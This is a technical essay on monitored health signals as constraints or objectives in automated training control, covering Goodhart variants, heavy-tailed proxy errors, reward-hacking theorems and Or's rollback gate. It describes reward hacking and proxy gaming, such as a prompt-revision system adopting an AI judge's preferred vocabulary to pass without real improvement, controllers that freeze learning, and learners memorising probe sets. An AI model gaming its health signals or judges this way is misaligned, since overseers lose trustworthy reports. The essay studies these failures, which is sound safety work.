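# Monitored health signals as constraints or objectives in the automated control of machine learning

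## The learner, the controller and the monitored signal

A machine learning model is trained through repeated small corrections, often many thousands of them. Each time, the model produces answers, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the answers score better. Most adjustments help, but some do lasting damage. An odd batch of data or a numerical fault can destabilise training, and *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Barak Or, 2026) describes runs that diverge, collapse or degrade unnoticed after only a few bad updates.

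Engineers therefore track more than the score they want to raise. They may track the loss, a measure of error, on a probe set, which is a small fixed set of examples kept out of training. They may also track policy entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices, or the score on a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. These numbers matter mainly as evidence of the system's health, which engineers cannot measure directly.

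Once a program monitors health signals and acts on them, its designers must decide how it should use them. The program can maximise a signal, trade it off against performance, or only keep it past a threshold. Common advice favours the third option, which uses the signal as a constraint and never as a target. How far that advice holds depends on where the signal enters the training process and which parts of the system are optimised to raise it.

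### The control loop

The learner is the model together with the optimiser that proposes changes to it. The controller is an automated process that oversees the learner. In each cycle, the learner computes a change to its parameters, and the controller measures the changed model, for example by its loss on the probe set. The controller then applies a rule to the reading to decide whether to keep the change, alter a setting such as the learning rate (the size of each step), undo the change, or end the run. Or's controller checks every update and can only accept it or return to the last accepted state. Other controllers might take a reading every few thousand steps, or only at the end, to choose among finished models.

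*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares the ways optimisation exploits a faulty score, treats detecting a problem and having the authority to act on it as separate design choices. A held-out test can expose a problem, but the system still needs a rule for how to respond.

At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) already do much of the measuring. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), "The jagged frontier", tracks how much they speed up the company's own research. Between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.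 OpenAI has been slower to give agents authority, and the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

### Symbols and signs

Five symbols describe what a controller works with.

- J is the task score, the performance that developers are training the system to improve.
- M is the monitored signal, a measurement that the controller can read and takes as evidence of health.
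- H is true health, the property that M stands for. The controller cannot read it directly.
- τ (tau) is the threshold, the value of M that separates acceptable from unacceptable.
- λ (lambda) is the weight that a rule puts on M, or on a shortfall in M, when it adds either to J. A fixed penalty keeps λ constant. A multiplier is a λ that rises while M falls short of τ and sinks again once M clears τ with room to spare.

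Higher values of M indicate better health. Several papers use losses, where lower is better, so for these M is the negative of the loss. One design, for instance, accepts an update if the probe loss is no more than a tolerance ε above a running average of earlier readings. This is equivalent to requiring M ≥ τ, where τ = −(running average + ε). The threshold τ therefore changes with the running average during training.

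A better instrument would improve M but would still not give H itself. Wahi makes the same point about the true quality of a model's answers, which researchers approximate through independently written tests or expert review, both imperfect. If M improves under optimisation while H stalls or falls, this is a Goodhart failure. The risk grows with optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a search favours candidates with better values of a given measure.

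### Four rules and three runs

A controller, or the person who designs it, can put M to use under four rules:

1. maximise M;
2. maximise J + λM;
3. maximise J subject to M ≥ τ;
4. maximise J − λ·max(0, τ − M), which penalises only the shortfall.

Suppose three training runs have finished, both scores range from 0 to 100, τ is 70 and λ is 1. Bold type marks the run each rule picks.

| Run | J | Rule 1: M | Rule 2: J + λM | Rule 3: J, if M ≥ 70 | Rule 4: J − λ·max(0, 70 − M) |
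|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | **95** | **155** | 60 | 60 |
| B | 74 | 72 | 146 | **74** | 74 |
| C | 80 | 65 | 145 | ruled out | **75** |

Maximising M picks run A, the worst of the three at the task. The sum also picks A at λ = 1, but switches to C when λ is below two thirds. It never picks B, whatever the weight, because B's pair of scores lies below the straight line joining A's to C's. The constraint picks B and has no weight to tune. The shortfall penalty picks C at λ = 1, because C loses five points for falling five short on M and still beats B by one. If λ is above 1.2, the penalty picks B.

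The rules differ in how much they reward one more point of M. Under the sum, an extra point adds λ to the score whether M is at 40 or 95, so the search is always rewarded for raising M. Under the shortfall penalty, an extra point adds λ below the threshold and nothing above it. The constraint also gives no credit above the threshold, and no level of task performance makes up for a value below it. If the controller enforces the constraint through yes-or-no decisions (accept, reject, roll back, stop), the constraint is a gate.

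Constraints can reduce performance. Run C has the highest J, but it fails the requirement that M reach 70, so the constraint lowers the best available J by six points here. Where candidates vary continuously, the best solution typically falls exactly on τ, because raising M further would sacrifice J unnecessarily. Such a constraint is binding, meaning that relaxing it would raise J. If the run with the highest J already meets the threshold, the constraint has no effect on the result.

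### Goodhart and Simon

The contrast between a target and a requirement is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

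Strathern's wording is about targets and seems not to apply to constraints, but Goodhart's covers any use of a regularity for control. That includes using M as a constraint, as a controller does when it rejects every model with M below τ.

The formal treatment supports the broader reading. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) start from a regulator who cannot act on the true goal and so permits every state whose proxy value reaches a threshold. Although nobody in that model maximises the proxy, the threshold alone creates enough selection pressure for two of the four kinds of Goodhart failure they distinguish. They add that the importance of such failures depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy. So if constraints are safer than targets, it is because they apply less pressure, and how much less depends on the particular system.

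The idea of requiring only "good enough" comes from Herbert Simon, the American scholar of organisations, who coined the word satisficing in the 1950s. A satisficer sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. If nothing meets it after a while, the satisficer lowers the level. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways to satisfice: find the best answer for a simplified world, or find a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. He did not think either was better in general.

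Rule 3 satisfices in M but maximises in J, so "satisficing" describes only part of it. The search for a higher J continues at full strength and will take any route the constraint allows, including one on which M stays above τ while H falls. Eilon's *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making*, a paper on management problems with several goals, classes the conversion of goals into constraints as a method of optimising and treats satisficing as a separate category. Eilon's classification is right for a learner under constraint.

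### Where the signal acts

The same rule can act at different points in the loop. It acts most directly through the gradient, which determines which way the optimiser moves each parameter. If the training objective includes M, or a penalty on its shortfall, updates push the parameters towards values that raise M, whether by improving health or by exploiting a flaw in the measurement.

A controller can also keep M out of the gradient and use it to choose settings, for example by lowering the learning rate after M drops or changing the mix of training data. The learner then never computes how to raise M, although it trains under conditions that depend on M. The controller can instead use M as a gate, rejecting some of the changes that the learner proposes without reference to M. Or it can wait until several models are complete and use M to choose which one goes into use.

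The pressure from choosing among finished candidates has a theoretical bound. Suppose a selector draws n candidates independently from one source and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of winners and the original distribution is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. The bound is about 0.64 for 4 candidates and about 5.9 for 1,000. Wahi states it for answers sampled from a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to a controller that trains n models from different random seeds and keeps the one with the highest M.

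The danger of gradients or selection depends on whether they push towards answers that the evaluator misjudges, so the two can't be ranked by distance alone. Wahi shows this with a small example. Suppose three answers are equally likely and all worthless, but the evaluator wrongly gives full marks to one of them. It then overrates the average answer by one third of a mark. Shifting a good deal of probability towards an answer that the evaluator marks correctly, a divergence of 0.280, lowers the overestimate to 0.15. A tiny shift towards the misjudged answer, a divergence of 0.013, raises it to 0.40.

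A Goodhart failure can also occur without a gradient. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated process revised a language model's written instructions but not its parameters. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of the system's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

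### Selecting the learner, the controller or both

Using a monitored signal as a constraint specifies a rule, but not which part of the system the signal selects. Which part it selects affects how informative a good reading is afterwards.

If the monitored signal M is part of the training objective, training favours learners that score high on M. A high M at the end of training is then weak evidence that the learner's actual health, H, is high, because training would have raised M by exploiting a measurement flaw if that was easier. Requiring that the training objective never optimise M directly avoids this, but the requirement covers only the gradient. Developers could still select for M by trying a hundred controllers and keeping the one whose runs end with the highest M.

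In that case the signal determines which controller survives. The surviving controller is the one best at ending runs on a high reading, even if the learner never had access to M and every gate worked as designed. Rejecting almost every update is an easy way to protect a reading, because a model that does not change cannot get worse on a fixed probe set. A poor task score would reveal this strategy, but stopping runs when the reading is high by chance would be harder to detect. Wahi notes that a system can adapt to a score while its model's weights stay fixed, because a tuned selection procedure or a revised judge prompt can carry over information from earlier rounds.

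If the signal selects both the learner's parameters and the controller's settings, a flaw in M can affect either one or how they interact, and no independent measurement remains to reveal it. Partial separation also tends to weaken over time. A learner that receives only verdicts still gets some information from them, and Wahi warns that even aggregate feedback leaks information if it repeatedly influences selection or stopping. Wahi recommends restricting the feedback that components proposing changes receive from the evidence used to judge them, and holding back a final evaluation set once the monitoring set has become part of the development loop.

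The reserve also has to be independent of the flaw it is meant to detect. Fresh examples scored by the same biased judge will show that a model has memorised old cases, but they can miss the judge's bias. A second judge may reveal that bias but still be limited to the same narrow range of examples.

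## What happens when a health signal is maximised

Suppose a controller sets the learning rate of a training run and is rewarded only for stability, measured by how little the loss swings. It gets the highest reward by setting the learning rate to zero, which stops the parameters from changing, so the model learns nothing. The run really is stable, but stability is useful only if the model is also learning, and the reward doesn't include learning.

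A threshold on stability would also admit the frozen run, because a loss that never moves passes any limit on loss swings. But maximising J among the passing runs would not favour it, because an untrained model does badly at the task.

Actual designs usually mix stability with other aims. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *MAT-Agent*, built such a controller for image classifiers that attach several labels to each picture. Four small reinforcement-learning agents choose the data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the loss function. They choose again at regular intervals, for instance after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. All four receive the same reward:

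R = w₁ · f(ΔmAP) + w₂ · Stability + w₃ · Convergence − w₄ · Penalty

Here mAP is mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for these classifiers, ΔmAP is its latest change, and f magnifies large gains. Stability rises as the loss fluctuates less, Convergence measures how fast the loss falls, and Penalty lowers the reward for settings that are unstable or need a lot of computation. In one set of tests that varied the weights, the baseline weights were 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The reward is the weighted sum J + λM with extra terms, so a steadier loss always increases it.

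A frozen model would receive the full stability term and nothing for accuracy or convergence, so whether freezing gave a higher reward than training would depend on how the terms are weighted. Freezing might be more favourable late in a run, because the reward counts changes in accuracy rather than its level. The accuracy term therefore shrinks once the model has little left to gain, while the stability term does not. In practice, the learning-rate agent cannot choose a rate of zero, because it must pick from standard schedules, such as step decay, cosine annealing and one-cycle, which train at a positive rate for most of a run. This restriction removes the trivial optimum without changing the reward.

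Zhang and colleagues report no gaming of the stability term, but they also report no test for it. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their system reached an mAP of 92.8%, against 92.0% for the best rival, so the stability term at least did not stop the model from learning. The term's contribution is unclear because the reported results conflict. In one passage, raising its weight from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the standard deviation of the loss swings from 0.10 to 0.05. In another, the loss variance was higher at a weight of 1.2 (0.09) than at 0.6 (0.05), though that passage carries a note that the authors may need to verify it. The accuracy weight had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 increased mAP from 88.2% to 92.8%, but at 1.6 mAP fell to 86.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause. If so, even a direct reward for short-term gains in the task score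 can be too strong.

### Four ways for signal and health to part

Other failures are harder to see than a frozen run, and Manheim and Garrabrant sort them into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise alone. If M is H plus a random error, a candidate with a very high M probably has both a high H and a lucky error, so M overstates its health. Suppose a controller saves a copy of the model every hour and keeps the one with the lowest probe loss. That copy is probably good, but probably not as good as its score suggests, because a small probe set will suit some copies by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Accepting any candidate that passes a threshold reduces the luck in a typical accepted candidate, because passing takes less luck than getting the best score, but it also admits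 candidates with less real health.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range of M breaks down outside it. For example, a model with high policy entropy during normal training is often still exploring and improving, but at maximum entropy it chooses uniformly at random and has learned nothing. The relationship can break down because the rule was fitted to too narrow a range of data, because the system itself changes, or because the instrument behaves differently, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

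Thresholds help most with this variant, provided that τ lies inside the range where engineers have checked the relationship, because the rule then doesn't reward candidates for leaving that range. But if a high J goes with an extremely high M, the search for J will still push M above the checked range, and a minimum threshold will pass every such candidate. Excluding them also requires an upper limit on M.

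Causal Goodhart arises when a controller intervenes in the system instead of only choosing among its states. Across many past runs, a smooth loss curve may go with a healthy model because clean data produces both. If a controller lowers the learning rate to smooth the curve, it raises the signal M without changing the data, and the smoothness is no longer evidence about the data. The controller can intervene on a cause that M and the model's health H share, on a step that links them, or on M itself, as when a teacher alters the grades. This can happen even when the controller understands the system well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner with a good model of the wind still changes the wind by building many windmills.

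With a threshold, the controller acts only when M falls below τ, so it intervenes less often and less strongly. This helps somewhat, since extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones. However, the threshold doesn't affect which intervention the controller chooses. If lowering the learning rate is the easiest way to bring M back above τ, the run will pass the check with its underlying problem unfixed.

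The adversarial variant needs a second optimiser with a different goal. The learner can fill that role in training because its updates raise J. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases, the cobra effect and Campbell's law. In the cobra effect, named after a colonial bounty on dead cobras that supposedly led people to breed them, the regulator adds its metric to the agent's goal, giving a sum of the same form as J + λM. In Campbell's law, the regulator leaves incentives unchanged and only selects on a metric equal to the regulator's own goal plus an error X. An agent that knows this can select on its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, that product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over all states. But X tends to be positive among the states that pass the regulator's cut, so among those states a high product goes with success at the agent's goal.

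A gate removes the incentive to raise M beyond τ, which prevents much of the cobra effect. It does not prevent the failure under Campbell's law, because that failure arises from the cutoff at τ itself.

In all four variants, the signal and the search contribute to the risk separately. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes the gap between score and quality to the evaluator, and optimisation pressure to the policy that searches against it. Two systems with the same evaluator can therefore face very different risks if their search policies differ.

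### A thousand candidates

An example helps show when a threshold is better than maximising the signal. Suppose a controller must choose among 1,000 finished models. Each model's health H is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the controller sees M = H + E, where E is an error independent of H. It can keep the model with the largest M or accept any model with M of at least 1. If it also has a task score J, it chooses the model with the highest J among those with M of at least 1. The figures are averages over many repetitions.

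| Case | Rule | H of the chosen model | J of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Normal error, no task score | Largest M | 2.29 | – |
| | Any M ≥ 1 | 0.92 | – |
| (b) Heavy-tailed error, no task score | Largest M | about 0 | – |
| | Any M ≥ 1 | 0.54 | – |
| (c) Normal error, J unrelated to H | Largest M | 2.29 | 0 |
| | Best J with M ≥ 1 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| (d) Normal error, J = −H | Largest M | 2.29 | −2.29 |
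| | Best J with M ≥ 1 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

In case (a) the error is also standard normal, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest M averages about 4.58. Health and error contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average half of that, 2.29, is health. The gate passes about 240 models, with a mean M of 1.83 and a mean H of 0.92. Maximising M therefore selects a much healthier model on average than the gate does, even though M overstates the winner's health by 2.29 and that of a typical accepted model by only 0.92. The advice never to make the signal a target is wrong in this case for someone who cares only about getting the healthiest model.

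That verdict depends on how the error relates to health. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider normally distributed variables that may be dependent. If H has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, then at high M the expected H approaches M multiplied by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the multiplier is one half, as in case (a). They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive multiplier. Without that assumption, the multiplier can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, unhealthy models tend to have errors that raise M, and the multiplier is −0.25. The model with the largest M then has an average H of −1.15, and the models that pass the gate average −0.46. Both rules do worse than picking a model at random, but the gate does less damage.

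Case (b) keeps the error independent but draws it from a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with far thicker tails. The largest M among 1,000 models is now typically in the hundreds, and nearly all of it is error. The model with that M has an average H below 0.01, about the same as a model picked at random. The gate still helps because its threshold is modest, and the models that pass have a mean H of 0.54. Raising τ from 1 to 10 lowers that mean to about 0.10.

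The strongest argument for a constraint applies only when the choice serves a second purpose besides health. In case (c), J is another standard normal score, unrelated to H and E. With no gate, the controller could choose a model with a J of 3.24. Choosing the model with the largest M gives all of that up, because the healthiest-looking model is only average at the task. With the gate, the controller chooses the model with the highest J among the roughly 240 that pass, which is about 2.8. It gives up less than half a point of J and gains 0.92 in health.

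In case (d), the only change is that whatever improves the task score damages health, so J = −H. The controller therefore selects the least healthy model that passes the gate. Its H averages about −1.2, compared with 0 for a random pick and −3.24 for the controller's choice with no gate. To pass with an H of −1.2, a model needs an error of at least 2.2 in its favour. Only about 1.4 in every 1,000 models have an H of −1 or lower and still pass, but selecting for J picks one of them about three times in four. Wahi, following a hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, calls this amplification, meaning that optimisation makes a proxy's rare mistakes common. Doubling the threshold to 2 raises the average H only to about −0.5.

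In case (d) the controller follows the common advice exactly and still ends with a less healthy model than random selection would have given. Maximising M would have given an H of 2.29 but a terrible task score. Most real systems presumably fall between (c) and (d), since a task score seldom conflicts with health as completely as in (d). How well a gate works depends on whether the models with high J are disproportionately those it passes by mistake, which cannot be determined from the readings of M.

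### The tails of the error

The contrast between cases (a) and (b) comes entirely from how often E takes extreme values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that later grew into a conference paper, explains why this matters. Under a normal distribution, a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being five or more above it. Each further step is much rarer than the one before, so a very high sum is most likely to combine fairly high health with fairly high error. With heavy tails, a further step is only slightly rarer, and almost all of a very high sum comes from the component with the heavier tail.

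El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalise this as theorems in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep the top fraction of candidates by M and track the correlation between M and the true goal as that fraction shrinks. They call it weak Goodhart if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong Goodhart if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. Their results below assume that error and goal are independent. In a power law, the chance of an extreme value falls only as a power of its size, and every power law here falls fast enough to have finite variance.

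| Health H | Error E | As selection on M tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and expected H levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero very slowly and expected H keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative; expected H rises, then falls back to its starting average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than H | The correlation approaches 1 |
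| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than H | The correlation turns negative |

A vanishing correlation is not alarming in itself. In the normal case, M stops distinguishing among the very best candidates, but their health keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also uses "benign" for cases in which optimisation stays useful because the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

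For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a controller should be. If M and H have correlation ρ before any selection, choosing a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, a controller can keep roughly the top half, and at 0.99 the top 14%. Keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and picking one model out of 1,000 requires about 0.9999995, which no realistic health signal will have. The limit is specific to heavy-tailed errors. In case (a), where the errors are not heavy-tailed, picking one in 1,000 works well even though the correlation is only 0.71.

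In the worst case, the error in the health signal M depends on true health H. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of H, but its tail is thicker when H is lower. Expected health then falls without limit as selection on M tightens. An engineer who checked only the error's average and variance at each level of health would not detect the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple content recommender. It adjusts what it shows in steps whose size depends on a parameter, and the user's tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. Choosing this parameter is similar to a controller's task of tuning one setting. The score used to choose it underestimated the drift. Over 100,000 parameter values, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best achievable satisfaction was 56,539, but the parameter with the highest score,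 61,099, gave a satisfaction of 986, less than 2% of the best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence, which seems right for a model this small.

### Raising a threshold without limit

Theorems about extreme selection apply to gates as well. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model optimisation as accepting anything with M of at least t and then raising t without limit. They remark that this could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. Two of their theorems say what happens to health, in each case with H and E independent:

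- If E is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), H has a finite mean, and the tail of H is sufficiently lighter than that of E, the expected H of the accepted candidates returns to the average over all candidates.
- If the tail of E falls off faster than any exponential, and H has a finite mean and no upper bound, the expected H of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

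*When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter objected that an outcome no worse than not optimising is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. The objection still holds in substance, because with independent errors, maximising M wastes effort but does not push health below where it started. Harm requires some dependence, either between error and health or, as in case (d), between the task score and health.

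Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train language models against a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. They construct these policies by raising the combined probability of outputs with a reward above some very high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average reward by about c. As t grows, c/t approaches zero, and so does the divergence. If the heavy tail comes from error and true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the original model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the safeguard works, and quality can rise without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

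Whether a given health signal has light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors must be tested, and there is little evidence so far. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the medium one also on 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normal, though the medium model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, on sequences that the language model would almost never produce. These results suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. A signal confined to a fixed range, such as a test score out of 100, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. However, if a signal is bounded artificially, for example by clipping a trading system's profits to a fixed range, the system has no reason to take account of very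 large gains or losses.

Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they suggest its absence is the likely reason why reward models with light tails still show overoptimisation. In one of their counterexamples, H is standard normal, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when H is between −1 and 1 but is exactly zero otherwise. The signal is therefore perfectly accurate for the healthiest candidates. However, the wide errors in the middle band produce an extreme M much more often than health alone does, so nearly everything above a high threshold comes from that band. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of expected H at zero. It is in fact 1, because a higher H within the band still makes a candidate more likely to pass, but they are right that health stops rising. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, health would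 rise without limit, so making the signal more accurate for the healthiest candidates made selection worse.

Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that people usually worry about proxies because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, which is nothing like adding independent noise. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people until the world fills up with pictures of smiling faces. The reply was that this extremal failure is probably more important overall, but that the post had set out to model the regressional one. The theorems therefore describe what happens to a maximised signal in the best case. They identify errors that ruin it even when everything else is favourable, but a signal that avoids those errors may still fail in another way.

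### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when there is a signal that is safe to maximise however hard the system searches. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions that may involve chance, by their expected total reward. A proxy is hackable relative to a set of policies if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise it is unhackable, and no change of policy within the set can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

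"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a better proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is still unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then ranks a clean attic and bedroom above a clean kitchen, which is worth more than both combined.

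The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains every policy within some small region of policy space, as the set of all randomised policies does. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two non-constant functions of this kind point in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The set of policies whose reward is close to the maximum also contains such a region, so a high threshold on the proxy does not remove the possibility of hacking.

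Turning M into a pass or a fail and training the learner to pass more often makes the threshold a target again, so the theorem still applies. Suppose the pass mark is 70. A policy that always scores 69 never passes, while one that scores 70 half the time and 0 otherwise passes half the time, with an average score of 35. Maximising the pass rate favours the second policy, even though its average is much lower.

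Skalse and colleagues prove a more favourable result for finite sets of policies. If the policies do not all behave alike, some informative proxy is unhackable without simply copying the true ranking. This result applies to a controller that chooses among finished models. However, the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and constructing one requires knowledge of the true reward. An ordinary noisy signal will not qualify, because among 1,000 candidates with M = H + E, the noise is practically certain to put some pairs in the wrong order.

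This definition is deliberately strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever find it, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable proxies often cause no trouble. They conclude that safety has to come from limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, unless developers give up reward maximisation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives two further theorems that support the case for limits. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy carrying that amount with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. These constraints limit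 what the agent can do, so they weaken the search itself, whereas a floor under M does not.

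## Gates that accept, reject or roll back an update

A gate can enforce a floor under M at every single update, as Or's controller does.

Before training starts, the controller measures the average loss y on a probe set of 16 fixed examples. It stores this value as a reference r and saves a snapshot of the model. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The optimiser computes an update from the current batch of training data. The result is a proposed set of parameters and a proposed optimiser state, meaning the running statistics (such as momentum) that an optimiser carries from one step to the next.
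2. The controller measures y on the proposed parameters and subtracts r. Or calls the difference the innovation, a term from control theory for the gap between a measurement and its expected value.
3. If y − r ≤ ε, the controller accepts the parameters and the optimiser state and saves both as the new snapshot. It also moves the reference towards the new reading, from r to (1 − α)r + αy. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the reference follows.
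4. If y − r > ε, the controller restores the parameters and the optimiser state from the snapshot and leaves r unchanged.

A rollback has to restore the optimiser's state as well as the parameters. AdamW, the optimiser in Or's experiments, divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size, so enormous gradients from a rejected update would distort later steps if that estimate were kept. The snapshot is always the last accepted state, so a rejection loses one step of progress.

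### Conditions on the signal

The signal must meet three conditions, according to Or. In ordinary training it must stay close to its reference, so that the gate rarely interferes. A destabilising update must move it much further than ordinary fluctuations do. And the training objective must not optimise it, a condition Or calls externality.

The other two conditions are of little use without externality. If the 16 probe examples were part of the training data, the learner could memorise them and keep their loss near zero while its performance on everything else got worse. The gate would then accept almost any update.

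According to Or, the training loss also has a practical drawback. It is computed on the same batch that produced the update, so it varies from batch to batch, which leads to false alarms and late detection. Yet Or's list of suitable signals includes statistics of the training loss, which don't fit the externality condition well.

Large training runs use the training loss to decide when to roll back. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a monitor that rolled back the training of a 375-billion-parameter language model when its training loss stayed high. Using the training loss is defensible for detecting divergence, because a spike means the optimiser is failing to minimise its objective. A signal from outside that objective matters more when the optimiser succeeds, for example by overfitting or by exploiting a flaw in the objective, because the training loss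 then keeps improving.

Even with externality, the gate still selects updates by their probe loss, which may be a weak form of optimisation in itself.

### What the bound covers

Or proves that every accepted model has a probe loss y of at most r + ε, where r is the reference at the time of the decision. This follows directly from the acceptance rule, y − r ≤ ε. The model restored after a rejection is also within the limit. Its loss was at most ε above the reference when the controller accepted it, and the reference then moved towards it, so the gap is now at most (1 − α)ε. The proof does not depend on the optimiser or the shape of the loss, so the bound holds however bad the proposals are.

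However, the bound is relative to r, and r moves. Each accepted step can raise r by up to αε. After n − 1 accepted steps, r can therefore be (n − 1)αε above its starting value, and the next step can add ε to that. The probe loss can rise by ε + (n − 1)αε in n accepted steps. Or also derives a limit for many steps, nε, which is correct but much looser. With α = ε = 0.1, the figures are:

| Accepted steps | Largest possible rise in probe loss | Or's limit for many steps |
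|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 250 | 2.59 | 25 |

A run reaches these values only if every update uses its full allowance. But slow deterioration can pass the gate even when updates don't, because a probe loss that rises by αε or less at each step (0.01 in this example) never triggers a rejection. At that rate, a perfect classifier's loss could reach 2.5 after 250 steps without a rejection, which is worse than the loss of about 2.30 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

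An absolute ceiling C limits the probe loss of every accepted model, however long the run. The controller accepts an update only if y ≤ r + ε and y ≤ C. The check against the moving reference r still rejects updates that cause a sudden jump in loss but stay below the ceiling.

The loss ceiling C is hard to choose. A value of 2.5 may suit the start of a run but is far too loose once the loss has fallen to 0.5. The controller can instead set C to the lowest accepted loss so far plus a fixed allowance, so the ceiling falls as the model improves. But one unusually low reading could then make the gate too strict. If no later proposal passes, the run stalls, because rejections change neither the model nor the thresholds.

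Absolute limits also go out of date when the data change. The monitor in *K2-Horizon* rolls back if ten consecutive training losses all exceed 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase of training and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second, which used a different mix of data, so a healthy model's loss would usually have exceeded 0.97. The K2 Team notes that engineers must retune such thresholds whenever the range of the loss shifts.

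Even with a ceiling, the bound applies only to the signal, not to the model's true health. If the 16 probe examples are a random sample from ten equally common classes, on average nearly two classes will have no example. A model could stop recognising one of those classes and still pass.

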